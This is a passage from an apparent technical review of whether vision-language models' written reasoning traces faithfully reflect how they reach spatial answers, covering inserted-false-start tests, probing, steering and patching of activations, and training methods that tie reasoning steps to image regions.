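Zhao and colleagues also measured how often the answer matched the conclusion of the trace. They call this faithfulness, but they explain that it doesn't show that the trace produced the answer. A language model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether the two matched. To check its judgments, eight people labeled 600 outputs from two of the models, SpaceR and ViGoRL. Qwen3-32B's judgment matched the majority human label 92% of the time, and when it differed, it usually reported a contradiction that people didn't see.

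Human labelers judged that the answer contradicted the trace in 29% of the 600 outputs, two thirds of which came from questions with a false start. Many of the contradictory outputs had the right answer. In one, the question was where some yellow apples were, and the inserted text placed them at the top of the picture. SpaceR then wrote that the picture was divided into four boxes, with the yellow apples in the top one, and concluded that they were at the top. But it answered "bottom right", which was correct.

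The models that kept the most accuracy after a false start were also the ones whose traces most often contradicted their answers. This would make sense if those models can get the answer from the picture without using the text of the trace. SpaceR's results fit this explanation. Suppressing its reasoning changed its accuracy by less than 1.5 points on four of the five benchmarks. It also tended to answer correctly despite false text when it had originally been confident of the right answer. As a predictor of which questions it would still get right, its initial confidence scored 0.945, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Vision-R1, the score was only 0.637.

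SpaceR's behavior seems to conflict with Zhang's finding that open-weight models follow their text. This may be because Zhang's models had written the text themselves, whereas SpaceR was continuing from somebody else's claim. Training may also matter. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with rewards for correct answers, accuracy rose but agreement between trace and answer generally fell. Such rewards don't depend on whether the two are consistent. Neither explanation has been tested directly, so dependence on the trace is best measured for each model and task.

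Four commercial models, o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost less accuracy and contradicted themselves less often. But Zhao and colleagues couldn't insert text into these models' hidden reasoning, so they put the false start in the prompt and told the models to continue from it. The test therefore also measured how well the models followed that instruction.

In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked how many bananas were in a picture whose caption falsely said there were zero. In its trace, the model correctly counted four, but then reasoned that the question was probably a logic puzzle in which the caption was a premise, and it answered "0". The model misinterpreted the task, but it openly gave the caption as the reason for its answer.

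*Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) avoids some of this ambiguity. It places a false, true or neutral statement at the start of the model's own reasoning, where it looks like an intermediate step instead of an instruction from the user. It also includes matching questions that replace the picture with text. If a model corrects a false statement when the evidence is in text but not when it is in a picture, the problem lies in checking pictures rather than in self-correction generally.

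### A real cause that leaves out its own cause

Text can determine an answer and still mislead readers about where the answer came from. For example, Qwen3-VL-8B's trace placed the hexagon on top in both twin pictures. The swaps and edits show that this model's answers usually follow such sentences, so the trace probably does well on causal faithfulness, but it fails on visual faithfulness in one of the two pictures because the hexagon is not on top there.

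The trace also omits what probably led the model to write that the hexagon was on top, though it does show what led to the answer "yes". It cites the overlap as evidence, but the model stated the same relation regardless of which shape was in front. More likely, the model was agreeing with what the question suggested.

The same can happen with an outside cue. Zhao and colleagues gave ViGoRL a photograph in which some books were closer to the camera than some shelves, with a caption stating that the shelves were closer. The model wrote that the shelves took up more of the foreground, gave coordinates for both objects, and answered "shelves". It never mentioned the caption. When the researchers added "But I could be wrong" to the caption, the model again argued at length that the shelves were closer, citing their size, detail and shadows, but answered "books".

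## Comparing traces with the model's internal states

When Qwen3-VL-8B placed the hexagon on top in both twin pictures, it may have lost the information about the overlap, or it may have computed the correct relation internally and written something else. The traces would look the same either way, so researchers have to examine the numbers the model computes between input and output to tell which happened.

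A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, between 28 and 64 in most of the models below. At every layer, it has a vector for each token, which it updates with information from earlier tokens. These vectors are the model's activations.

### Probes, steering and patching

Suppose a photograph shows a mug to the left of a kettle, and the user asks whether the mug is to the left or right of the kettle. A researcher can examine the activation $h$ at the word "mug" in three ways.

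A **probe** is a simple classifier trained on this activation from many photographs to tell whether the mug is on the left or the right. A linear probe learns weights $w$ and a constant $b$, and predicts "left" when $w \cdot h + b > 0$. If the probe succeeds on new photographs, the activation contains information about the mug's position.

**Steering** changes the activation. The researcher averages the activations for mugs on the right, subtracts the average for mugs on the left, and adds the difference while the model processes the original photograph:

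$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,(\mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{left}}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the model now answers "right" more often than it does after the addition of a random vector of the same length, this direction affects its answer.

In **patching**, the researcher runs the model on a mirrored copy of the photograph, saves the activation at "mug", and inserts it into the run on the original. Patched activations come from an actual run of the model, whereas steering can create activations that never occur in normal use.

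A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the fact. The researcher trains the probe on correct labels, and the model has no such training for reading its own activations. Information about a photograph's layout may be present whatever the user asks, so a probe might find the mug's position while the model is answering a question about its color. The probe can also succeed by detecting something correlated with the fact, such as the words written so far.

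In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example of spatial information that a model encodes but doesn't use. They trained probes to recover which part of the picture each visual token came from. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, an older open model, the probes did best around layer 14. Yet the model correctly answered only 24.8% of four-option questions about spatial relations, which is no better than guessing.

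### How a model ties an object to a place

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) defines binding as the ability to tell which features belong to which objects in a scene. For example, a model that detects a mug, a kettle, and the positions left and right must still match each object to its position. People do this easily, usually without noticing, but VLMs are much worse at it, particularly when objects are crowded together or share features.

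*Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) describes how VLMs use locations in the picture to distinguish objects. The models have internal labels, called position IDs, that stand for a place regardless of what is there. One group of attention heads, the units in each layer that gather information from other tokens, computes the position ID of the object in question. A second group uses this ID to retrieve the object's features. For example, if the user asks for the color of the mug, the model finds the mug's place and then retrieves the color there.

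Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, traced how position information gets from the picture to the words. They ran a model on a photograph and its mirror image with the same question. At one layer, they replaced some of the original activations with those from the mirrored run. Let $P$ be the probability of the answer that is right for the original photograph. They measured

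$$\text{belief shift} = \frac{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{mirrored}}},$$

which is 0 if the replacement has no effect and 1 if the model answers as though it had received the mirrored photograph.

Replacing the visual tokens had a strong effect in early layers and almost none later, while replacing all the text tokens had more effect in later layers. Replacing only the words for the objects mattered in a narrow band of middle layers. Kang and colleagues infer that the model copies an object's position into the activation of the word that names it, and then reasons with the words.

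A control that changed the photograph's colors instead of mirroring it gave very noisy results. This offers limited reassurance because new colors barely change an answer about left and right, so the formula divides by a number close to zero and can produce almost any value.

The researchers then isolated the position information. They placed rendered objects in each cell of a four-by-four grid, on random natural backgrounds, and recorded the activation $\phi_o(i,j)$ at the word for object $o$ when it was in cell $(i,j)$. For $N$ objects with average activations $\bar\phi_o$, the spatial ID of a cell is

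$$\Delta(i,j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{o}\left[\phi_o(i,j) - \bar\phi_o\right].$$

Subtracting the average removes most of the information specific to a mug or a kettle and leaves the cell's contribution. When the researchers projected the 16 spatial IDs onto a horizontal and a vertical direction, they formed roughly a four-by-four grid.

Kang and colleagues offer a simple explanation of where these vectors come from. When the model processes the word "mug", attention is strongest on the visual tokens that show the mug. It copies information from those tokens, including the code $\psi$ that marks their place in the picture. In a simplified model with one attention head,

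$$\Delta(i,j) \approx M\left(\psi(i,j) - \bar\psi\right),$$

where $M$ is a fixed matrix and $\bar\psi$ is the average code. A linear fit of this kind explained about 85% of the variation in the spatial IDs. The researchers expect the real mechanism to be messier.

To test whether the IDs affect answers, they steered 11 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Steering with the IDs most likely to reverse an answer reversed it in about 64.5% of cases in the median model, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length. The intervention is disruptive even with random vectors, but the gap is large enough to show that the IDs affect answers. Moving an object's ID also changed answers about whether it was near another object or between two others.

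A two-dimensional grid has no axis for depth. When Kang and colleagues steered LLaVA-1.5 7B with IDs that differed only in height, its answers about what was in front changed along with its answers about what was above. Their paper is inconsistent about which directions go together. The steering results link "above" with "front", but one description of the word activations links "above" with "behind". The results therefore show that the model confuses height and depth, but not that it follows the "lower is closer" rule that Zhang found in other small models.

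When LLaVA-1.5 7B and Llama 3.2 11B gave wrong answers about left and right, the positions they represented internally tended to be wrong too, so the models don't seem to have misreported positions they had right. Blurring parts of the photographs suggested that LLaVA's errors began in the vision encoder and Llama's began later, when position information passed to the words.

Most of this work concerns direct answers, but writing can also change how a model handles several objects. Earlier studies found that VLMs do better on crowded scenes when they point to objects by writing coordinates. Haputhanthri and Campbell (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, found that training a model to point this way produces an internal search routine, which they compare to how people attend to objects one at a time. Coordinates in a trace can therefore be part of the computation, even though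 ViGoRL also wrote them for a blank gray picture.

### Answers that survive without exact locations

A trace may give the coordinates of two objects and then state how they are related, as if the model had compared the coordinates. Liu and colleagues tested whether models need precise locations to answer questions about relations. They used 614 photographs of simple arrangements, such as one household object to the left of or in front of another. In separate tasks, the models had to draw a box around each object and choose the right relation from four options.

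The researchers replaced the visual tokens covering one object with an average vector computed from many other images. As a control, they replaced the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B in percent. "Target" is the object whose position the question asks about, and "reference" is the object it is compared with.

| Tokens replaced | Target boxed correctly | Reference boxed correctly | Relation correct | Relation correct, random tokens replaced |
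|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 86.6 | 96.1 | – |
| Target | 19.6 | 86.3 | 94.8 | 95.4 |
| Target and a one-token border | 2.6 | 84.7 | 89.7 | 94.5 |
| Reference | 84.3 | 25.6 | 95.8 | 95.0 |
| Reference and a one-token border | 83.3 | 4.3 | 92.8 | 95.1 |

Without the target's tokens, the model could rarely draw an accurate box around the target, but it still got almost every relation right. Liu and colleagues conclude that spatial answers need a rough layout but not exact object boundaries.

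The result rests mainly on Qwen. LLaVA-1.5 7B was near chance before any tokens were replaced, and the 13-billion-parameter version got only 40.2% of the relations right, so neither had much accuracy to lose. The photographs also make the task easy. If a kettle and a mug stand side by side and only the kettle is visible, its position in the frame may reveal where the mug is. Replacing both objects at once would have been a harder test. The vision encoder also mixes information between neighboring patches before the researchers replace the tokens, which may explain why removing the border lowered accuracy more.

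When they instead blocked attention from the text to the object tokens in every layer, performance on both tasks fell sharply. Blocking may have done more harm because the text can't use a blocked token at all, whereas a replaced token can still pick up information from other tokens in later layers. The result also supports Liu and colleagues' view that the model needs some information about the objects, even if not their outlines.

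In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the answer appears well after position information does. Probes recovered the position of visual tokens best at layer 10. The logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to each intermediate layer, showed the correct relation near chance in the early layers and rising sharply only after layer 19. The probes recover a token's place in the picture but don't identify the object there, so this timing doesn't show when the model links an object to its position.

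Liu and colleagues next looked for the attention heads that do each job. They took up to 50 pairs of photographs per model, with the target present in one and digitally removed from the other. They copied the output of one head at a time from the first run into the second. If $L$ measures how improbable the model finds the correct output, the share of the loss that a head restores is

$$\text{MF} = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{patched}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{present}}}.$$

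A value of 1 means that one head makes up for the missing object, but most heads scored near 0. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the heads that mattered for relations clustered around layers 16 to 20. Only two of its ten most important heads for relations were also among the ten most important for drawing boxes, and the overlap was just as small in the LLaVA models.

Switching off the heads for relations hurt accuracy on relations most, but switching off the heads for boxes also hurt it substantially. The model seems to use some of the same information about the objects for both tasks, but to process it mostly with different heads. An incorrect box in a trace is therefore weak evidence that the model guessed the relation, and a correct box doesn't show that the model used it to work out the relation.

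### When an object's position reaches the answer

Position information can affect a model's direct answer but have little influence once the model reasons in writing. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, tested ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each question asked which quarter of a photograph contained a named object and gave four lettered options.

For each quarter, they averaged the activations at the object's name, using photographs other than the one being tested. They then steered the model from the correct quarter toward another one. Their main measure is how often the model's preferred letter became the target, minus how often this happened with a random vector of the same length. The first three columns of numbers show this effect in percentage points, at each model's most responsive layer. The last two show accuracy in percent when the models wrote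 up to 128 tokens of reasoning and an answer.

| Model | Effect, asked for a letter only | Effect, asked to think step by step | Effect, asked to describe the object's place and then give a letter | Accuracy with a trace, unsteered | Accuracy with a trace, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 15.6 | 12.0 | 13.6 | 20.0 | 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 8.9 | 0.3 | 11.7 | 9.2 | 6.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 16.8 | 0.6 | 10.3 | 55.8 | 40.6 |
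| InternVL2.5-8B | 16.8 | 4.2 | 15.3 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 23.6 | 0.0 | 16.4 | 33.3 | 27.5 |
| InternVL3-14B | 9.7 | 0.0 | 11.7 | 60.8 | 47.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 17.8 | 0.0 | 9.2 | 30.0 | 26.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.7 | 0.0 | 6.4 | 45.8 | 30.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 8.1 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 55.8 | 49.4 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 32.5 | 0.0 | 40.3 | 41.7 | 41.1 |

When the models had to answer with only a letter, steering changed the preferred answer in all ten. Two controls support this result. Steering along the wrong axis, or at a word that didn't name the object, changed the effect by no more than about three points.

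Wang and Xu report that steering had almost no effect in the first layers, and they conclude that models encode a position well before they use it. They didn't measure the encoding separately but relied on earlier work by Kang and colleagues. On a second set of photographs, steering at layer 4 already had an effect of about eight points in the four models they report in detail, so the delay between encoding and use may be short.

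Asking the models to think step by step nearly eliminated the effect in eight of the ten. Asking them to describe where they saw the object restored it. Wang and Xu interpret this as a gate on the route from the object's name to the answer, which abstract reasoning closes and visual description keeps open.

A simpler possibility is that the difference depends on whether the model is about to give a letter, rather than on the kind of reasoning it will do. These measurements come from before the model had written anything. After "Let's think step by step," a model is about to begin a sentence, so its preference among the letters A to D at that moment may have little to do with its eventual answer. The direct prompt and the prompt that restored the effect both end by asking for only a letter.

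One of their follow-up tests avoids this problem. They had three models each write a trace, stopped just before the answer letter, and steered the object's name in the question while keeping the trace fixed. They measured the change in the target letter's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability.

| Model | Logit change with no trace | Logit change after a trace | Effect on the preferred letter after a trace (points) |
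|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.86 | 0.43 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.25 | 0.31 | 1.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 1.85 | 0.54 | −0.5 |

After a trace, changing the object's position in the model's internal states still raised the target answer's score, but by a half to less than a third as much as before the trace. In two of the three models, it hardly ever changed the answer letter the model preferred. This agrees with Zhang's picture swaps, a different kind of intervention in which models mostly followed the fixed text when the picture changed. The before-and-after comparison is approximate because the tests with traces include only cases in which the model reached an answer letter.

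Steering had more effect when the model wrote its trace afterward. In that case, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, InternVL3-14B and Gemma-3-12B lost 13 to 16 points of accuracy. The altered position may have changed the trace, which may then have changed the answer. Comparing the steered and unsteered traces would test this directly. Some of the loss came from general disruption, since steering made the three models name the target quarter only 6 to 12 points more often than a random vector did.

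The accuracy figures for several other models are hard to interpret. Qwen2.5-VL-32B and InternVL2.5-8B scored far below the 25% expected from guessing, possibly because many traces hit the 128-token limit before reaching an answer. In a related test, about 40% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's outputs of that length contained no usable answer.

The results for Janus-Pro-7B show why complete answers are worth checking. Steering affected its preferred letter more than any other model's, but never lowered its accuracy by even one point when it wrote out a full reply.

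Wang and Xu also searched for attention heads that block position information when a model is asked to reason. In InternVL3-8B, switching off one head in layer 27 increased the effect of steering by 6.3 points under the step-by-step prompt, but by only 0.7 points under the letter-only prompt. They found no such head in LLaVA-OneVision-7B. The InternVL3-8B result is tentative, partly because the effect before the head was switched off was 9.5 points in this test but zero in the main results.

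### The true relation behind a false sentence

Zhang used a probe to examine the moment when a trace goes wrong. The images were the cue-balanced drawings of overlapping shapes, in which only the overlap reliably shows which shape is in front. Zhang gave three models their own saved traces and recorded the activation at the end of the first phrase that stated a relation, such as "in front of".

A probe could do well here just by detecting the written claim, which is often true. Zhang prevented this by training a separate probe for each claim. For example, one probe has to distinguish, among traces containing the claim that the queried shape is in front, those where it really is in front from those where it isn't.

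Across true and false claims together, the probes recovered the true order with a balanced accuracy of 0.88 to 0.93. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the two possible orders, so guessing scores 0.5. For false claims that had turned a correct direct answer into a wrong one, the probes recovered the true order in 84% of cases for Qwen3-VL-8B, 87% for Molmo-7B-D and 96% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Much of this success didn't depend on the picture. Zhang trained new probes on activations from runs that paired the same text with a plain gray picture, and a classifier on the words alone.

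| Model | Direct accuracy (%) | Probe after the relation | Same, gray picture | Words alone | Probe just before the relation word | Same, gray picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.9 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 88.2 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.4 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.68 |

The words help because a trace usually describes the shapes' sizes and heights before saying which is in front, and some descriptions tend to precede false claims. For Qwen3-VL-8B and Molmo-7B-D, the probe lost only about a third of its advantage over guessing with the gray picture.

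The original probe's predictions depended partly on the picture. Many of them changed when Zhang kept the text fixed and substituted the twin picture. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the share that matched the twin's order rose from 9% to 60%.

Zhang then tried to use this information to correct the traces. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the test used 222 false claims that had replaced correct direct answers. Zhang steered the model toward the true order and had it rewrite the rest of the trace. Without steering, 7.2% of the claims were right on the second attempt. With the strongest steering, 20.3% of the claims and 22.5% of the answers were right. Depending on the strength, steering toward the true order corrected 4 to 8 percentage points more answers than steering in a random direction.

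These gains disappeared on a mixed set of 300 questions, which included many that the model had already answered correctly. Accuracy was 77.0% without steering and between 75.0% and 77.0% with it. Uncertainty about which way to steer doesn't explain this, because accuracy was still only 75.3% when Zhang chose the direction with a second probe that was wrong on just one of the 300 questions. That probe was trained at the point where the model gives a direct answer. Strong steering corrected some false traces but damaged others that had been right, and random vectors did similar damage.

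Changing the words in the trace worked far better. Zhang replaced the commit sentence, where the model's preferred answer becomes permanently wrong, with a true statement, and Qwen3-VL-8B then answered 92.3% of 247 such questions correctly. With a neutral sentence instead, it answered 12.6% correctly.

### Miswritten truth or unusable information

The probe results may mean that the model represents the correct relation internally but writes the wrong one in its trace. This interpretation fits the probe's response to the twin pictures and Qwen3-VL-8B's direct answers, which were often right on the same drawings. An ambiguous phrase such as "on top" could cause such an error.

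The other interpretation is that the probe extracts information that the model can't use at that point. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is the best evidence for this. Its activations gave the highest probe score of the three models, and that score depended most on the picture, yet its direct answers were barely better than chance. If the model can't use the overlap even when it answers directly, the errors in its traces are not simply failures to write down information it could use.

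The timing also weakens the first interpretation, because the main figures come from the activation after the relation word, when the model has already chosen it. Just before that word, Qwen3-VL-8B's probe scored 0.80 with the real picture and 0.74 with a gray one. So the probe found only a little extra visual information at the point when that information could have prevented the error.

Failed steering doesn't show that a model ignores the relation, because the model may use it in a form that one direction at one layer doesn't capture. Even so, the evidence that the model stores the correct relation but misreports it is weak. The activations retain some information about the overlap, but Zhang's direct-answer tests are much better evidence that a model can use it. Zhang likewise says that the phrase "seeing right" is based on those answers, not on the probe.

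The answer may differ between models. Qwen3-VL-32B clearly used the overlap when it answered directly, but its probe scored only 0.82 at the relation word, compared with 0.76 with a gray picture. It gave the best direct answers but some of the weakest probe evidence, which is a good reason not to rank models by how much a probe can find in them.

### What access to activations adds

Internal tests can reveal differences between models that don't appear in the text. Two models may both write that the mug is left of the kettle, but steering the internal representation of the mug's position might change the answer in only one of them. If the written relation is wrong, a researcher can check whether the model had already encoded the mug's position incorrectly before it began to write. That would help a developer decide whether to improve the vision encoder or how the model describes what it encodes.

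These tests are less useful for discovering an unexpected influence. A probe for left and right won't reveal that a thick outline affected the answer unless the researcher thinks to test for outlines. Training a probe also requires many pictures whose correct answers the researcher already knows. Most of the experiments above therefore use simple questions with two or four possible answers.

Researchers also need to read activations and change them while the model runs, which outsiders can do only with open-weight models. The results in this section come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, several of them released in 2024 or earlier. When the picture was changed, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra often answered according to the new picture rather than their own text, but outside researchers can't trace how the new picture affected the answer inside the model. The companies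 that built these two models could run the same tests on them.

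## Training models to tie each step to the picture

Most of the models in the experiments described so far had no special training in describing a scene accurately. Some researchers now train models to mark the object each sentence refers to, so that a reader can check the sentence against the picture. Others give models good traces to imitate, or penalize signs that a model isn't using the picture. These methods can make traces look better grounded, but a trace becomes better evidence about the answer only if the model also relies on what it marks and writes. These studies test for that reliance much less often.

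### Boxes in the text

*Grounded Chain-of-Thought for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models to write the coordinates of a box around each object they mention. One question asks for the color of the plate in the hand of the woman beside the man. The reference trace locates the man, then the woman, then the plate, and answers "white". The plate's box is [0.530, 0.523, 0.268, 0.173], which lists its left edge, top edge, width and height as fractions of the picture.

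The training set has 23,028 such examples, and the test set has 994 that people checked. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the reference box is more than half of the area the two boxes cover together. The researchers then calculate a consistency score:

$$C = \frac{\text{answer and box both right}}{\text{answer right, box right, or both}}.$$

This score counts right answers with wrong boxes and wrong answers with right boxes as the same kind of failure. A reader who already has a right answer would rather know how often its box is wrong, which follows from the published figures. If $A$ is the share of right answers and $G$ the share of right boxes, the share of questions with both right is

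$$B = \frac{C(A+G)}{1+C},$$

and the share of right answers with a wrong box is $1 - B/A$. For the trained LLaVA-7B on questions about attributes, $A$ is 72.8%, $G$ is 66.7% and $C$ is 0.561. That makes $B$ 50.1%, so about 31% of the right answers had a wrong box. The last column below combines the results of this calculation for the three types of question in the test.

| Model | Answers right (%) | Boxes right (%) | Right answers with a wrong box (%) |
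|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 70.0 | 9.8 | 90 |
| LLaVA-7B, trained to write boxes | 74.5 | 63.3 | 31 |
| LLaVA-13B | 70.6 | 12.7 | 87 |
| LLaVA-13B, trained to write boxes | 76.4 | 67.1 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.1 | 64.3 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 74.8 | 39.6 | 55 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 65.2 | 40.1 | 56 |

Training helped the LLaVA models a great deal, but nearly a third of their right answers still came with a wrong box. Much of the improvement may come from practice with the format. The original LLaVA models seldom produced a usable box, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did about as well as the trained models without this training. The test scores only the box for the final object, so a trace could put the man and the woman in the wrong places and still pass if it located the plate.

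Wu and colleagues conclude that larger models are no less prone to this problem, since Qwen2.5-VL-72B was much less consistent than the 7B version. The comparison is weak because the untrained models in the table answered first and supplied a box in a later turn, so the box can't have contributed to the answer. When the researchers asked for the box first, the 72B model got 75% of the boxes right, but its share of right answers fell to 10%, probably because it returned a box without a usable answer in most cases. Since the model located 75% of the objects under this prompt and 40% under another, it has trouble with the procedure, and the test can't show how much trouble it has with the pictures.

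Two perfect boxes are usually enough to show that a mug is to the left of a kettle, but they can't show which one is in front, because the boxes could be the same either way. Zhang found that a model can fill this gap with a "lower is closer" rule. Without any additional training, seven open-weight models had to complete a form that named two overlapping shapes, gave their boxes, and stated which was partly hidden and which was in front. Nearly all the forms were complete, but on the twin pictures the entry for the front shape was right only 50% to 73% of the time. The models mostly followed the rule, and named the upper shape in 20% to 46% of the pictures, although it was in front in half of them.

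### Masks for each object

A mask marks the pixels that belong to an object. An accurate mask of the kettle would have a piece missing where the mug covers it, so masks can support a claim about depth in a way that boxes can't. In *Visual Reasoning Tracer*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to produce a mask for every object in the trace and another for the answer. The model writes a special token after naming an object, and a separate component converts that token into a mask. In one example about pancakes, the model marks objects as it reasons, then gives the smaller pancake and its mask as the answer.

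Their test has 304 questions, for which people checked the objects a good trace should mention. One score is the share of these objects that the trace marks, using the same overlap threshold of one half. Another is the average overlap between the successful masks and their objects. For models that can't draw masks, the segmentation program SAM2 drew them.

| Model | Expected objects marked in the trace (%) | Fit of those masks (%) | Fit of the answer's mask (%) |
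|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with SAM2 | 33.0 | 87.5 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B with SAM2 | 10.3 | 91.1 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with SAM2 | 14.7 | 91.7 | 51.7 |
| Sa2VA-4B, before training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 39.4 |
| R-Sa2VA-4B, after training | 66.3 | 87.3 | 59.5 |

R-Sa2VA, the trained model, marks far more of the expected objects, but it doesn't always find the answer more accurately. On questions about location, it marked 65.5% of the expected objects, compared with 13.0% for Qwen3-VL-4B with SAM2, yet their answer masks fit about equally well, at 55.3% and 55.9%. Evidently Qwen3-VL-4B could find the right object without marking the intermediate ones. R-Sa2VA did improve on its starting point by 16 points on these questions, but practice at finding answers could explain that gain just as well as better traces could.

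These are separate averages, so they don't show how often a right answer came with wrong masks. The first score also doesn't fall when a trace marks irrelevant objects, so marking everything in the picture could raise it. And because the score compares only the masks, a trace that says "the mug" while marking the kettle would get credit if both objects belong in the trace. The last stage of training doesn't fix either problem, because its reward compares masks only with those of the objects in the answer.

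### Pointers back to the picture

A model processes the coordinates it writes as ordinary text. *v1* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces a marker that also brings visual information back into the reasoning. When the model mentions part of a diagram, such as one bar in a bar graph, it can output pointers to the patches of the picture that show it. The model then receives a copy of each patch's vector as its next input, along with the words it has just written.

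At each step, the model scores every word in its vocabulary and every patch of the picture. If $h$ is its current internal state and $c_k$ is the vector for patch $k$, the patch's score is

$$\frac{L_q(h)\cdot L_k(c_k)}{\sqrt{D}},$$

where $L_q$ and $L_k$ are small learned layers and $D$ is the length of the vectors. The model chooses from the combined list, so it can write a word or point to a patch.

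Chung and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B this way on about 300,000 traces and tested it on three sets of math problems with pictures. It averaged 50.6%, compared with 45.3% for the original model. With pointing switched off, the trained model fell to 39.6%.

That drop is better evidence than a well-placed box, because it shows that removing the pointers changes answers. Some of the drop may come from disruption, since the model was trained with pointers. Copying patches from the wrong part of the picture would be a better test. If accuracy fell just as far, the model would need the content of the patches, and if it barely fell, the model would mainly need the familiar format.

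The training data also weakens the link between a pointer and the reasoning. One model first wrote the traces as plain text. A language model then picked out the phrases that referred to the picture, and an automatic procedure matched each phrase to a region. The pointers therefore show where a reader could check a phrase, which may not be what the original model used to write it. The tests score only answers to mathematics problems, so they don't measure how often the reasoning behind a right answer pointed to the wrong region, or how well the method would work on everyday spatial questions.

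### Imitating good traces

SpatialChain, the benchmark with reference traces based on scene graphs, also has a training set. Sousa and colleagues trained two Qwen3-VL models to reproduce its traces and answers. The 8B model's accuracy on the benchmark rose from 78.9% to 85.0%, and its shortcut rate fell from 26% to 22%. The 4B model's accuracy rose by 3.8 percentage points, and its shortcut rate fell from 26% to 19%.

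All of the gain in accuracy came from questions whose correct answer is "yes". The 8B model's accuracy rose from 81% to 93% on those questions but fell from 76% to 72% on questions whose correct answer is "no". The 4B model's accuracy on "no" questions fell by 13 points. Both models became more likely to answer "yes", which Sousa and colleagues elsewhere treat as a sign of relying on language priors.

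The lower shortcut rates are fragile too, because they depend on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.4 instead of 0.5, the rate rose after training, from 1.8% to 2.9% for the 8B model and from 1.0% to 2.0% for the 4B model. Training reduced the number of traces with middling scores and slightly increased the number with very low ones.

The 4B model got worse on two other tests of spatial reasoning, losing 7.3 points on ERQA and 3.4 on EmbSpatial-Bench. After training, all its outputs began with "Looking at", though none had before. Its traces on ERQA shrank to 15% of their earlier length. Sousa and colleagues argue that the model learned a new style without losing its spatial knowledge, partly because it could still handle relations such as left and right on EmbSpatial-Bench. They suggest mixing other kinds of examples into the training.

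The phrase "Looking at" is a good reason for caution about trained traces in general. The model presumably copied it from the reference traces, which a language model wrote from a scene graph without seeing the photograph. The phrase implies looking that did not happen when the references were written, and because the trained model repeats it every time, it gives a reader no information.

Style can also affect the scores, since Claude models both wrote the references and graded the results. OpenAI's judge gave a similar ranking, which suggests that a preference for Claude's wording isn't the whole explanation. But both judges used instructions that favor explicit spatial relations, so training on traces full of them would raise the scores even if the model reached its answers exactly as before.

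### Penalizing answers that ignore the picture

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *ProSR*, tried to reward reliance on the picture more directly. They first trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on 22,000 short spatial traces written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. They then ran reinforcement learning on 45,000 questions in two versions. One rewarded correct, properly formatted answers, and the other added two penalties to that reward. To test the effect of training, they asked 480 questions with the real pictures and again with blank ones.

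| Training | Accuracy with blank pictures (%) | Same answer for real and blank pictures (%) | Traces with a late rise in uncertainty (%) | Average accuracy on five spatial benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written examples only | 36.9 | 38.5 | 0.4 | 60.8 |
| Then reinforcement learning for right answers | 53.5 | 57.9 | 17.9 | 64.0 |
| Then reinforcement learning with ProSR's penalties | 32.1 | 33.8 | 0.2 | 69.3 |

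The second row matters most to readers of traces. Rewarding only right answers raised the model's benchmark accuracy, but it also made the model much better at answering without a picture. The 480 questions came from the same sources as the training questions, so the model had probably learned which answers were common there. A developer who checked only benchmark accuracy would see an improvement and miss that the model was relying more on common answers.

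ProSR's first penalty compares the model's uncertainty about each next token in two traces, one written with the real picture and one with a blank picture. Li and colleagues stretch or shrink the two sequences to the same length and scale each so that it adds up to 1. If the results are $z$ and $z'$, their similarity is

$$s = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t |z_t - z'_t|.$$

When both traces lead to the same answer, the penalty is $(s-0.4)/0.6$, with a minimum of 0 and a weight of 0.1. A similarity of $s=0.7$ therefore reduces the reward by 0.05. The second penalty applies when average uncertainty is clearly higher in the last 30% of the trace than in the middle.

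The improvement on the five benchmarks is evidence that the method helps, since neither penalty measures accuracy. The other columns are weaker evidence because they measure nearly the same quantities that the penalties target. The figures for ProSR don't correspond to whole numbers out of 480, so they may average several runs.

A model could also avoid the first penalty without using real pictures any more than before. A blank picture is easy to recognize, so the model could learn to respond to it differently, for example by changing its answer. That wouldn't show that the model uses the overlap in a photograph of a mug and a kettle. Twin pictures would test this better because both look normal.

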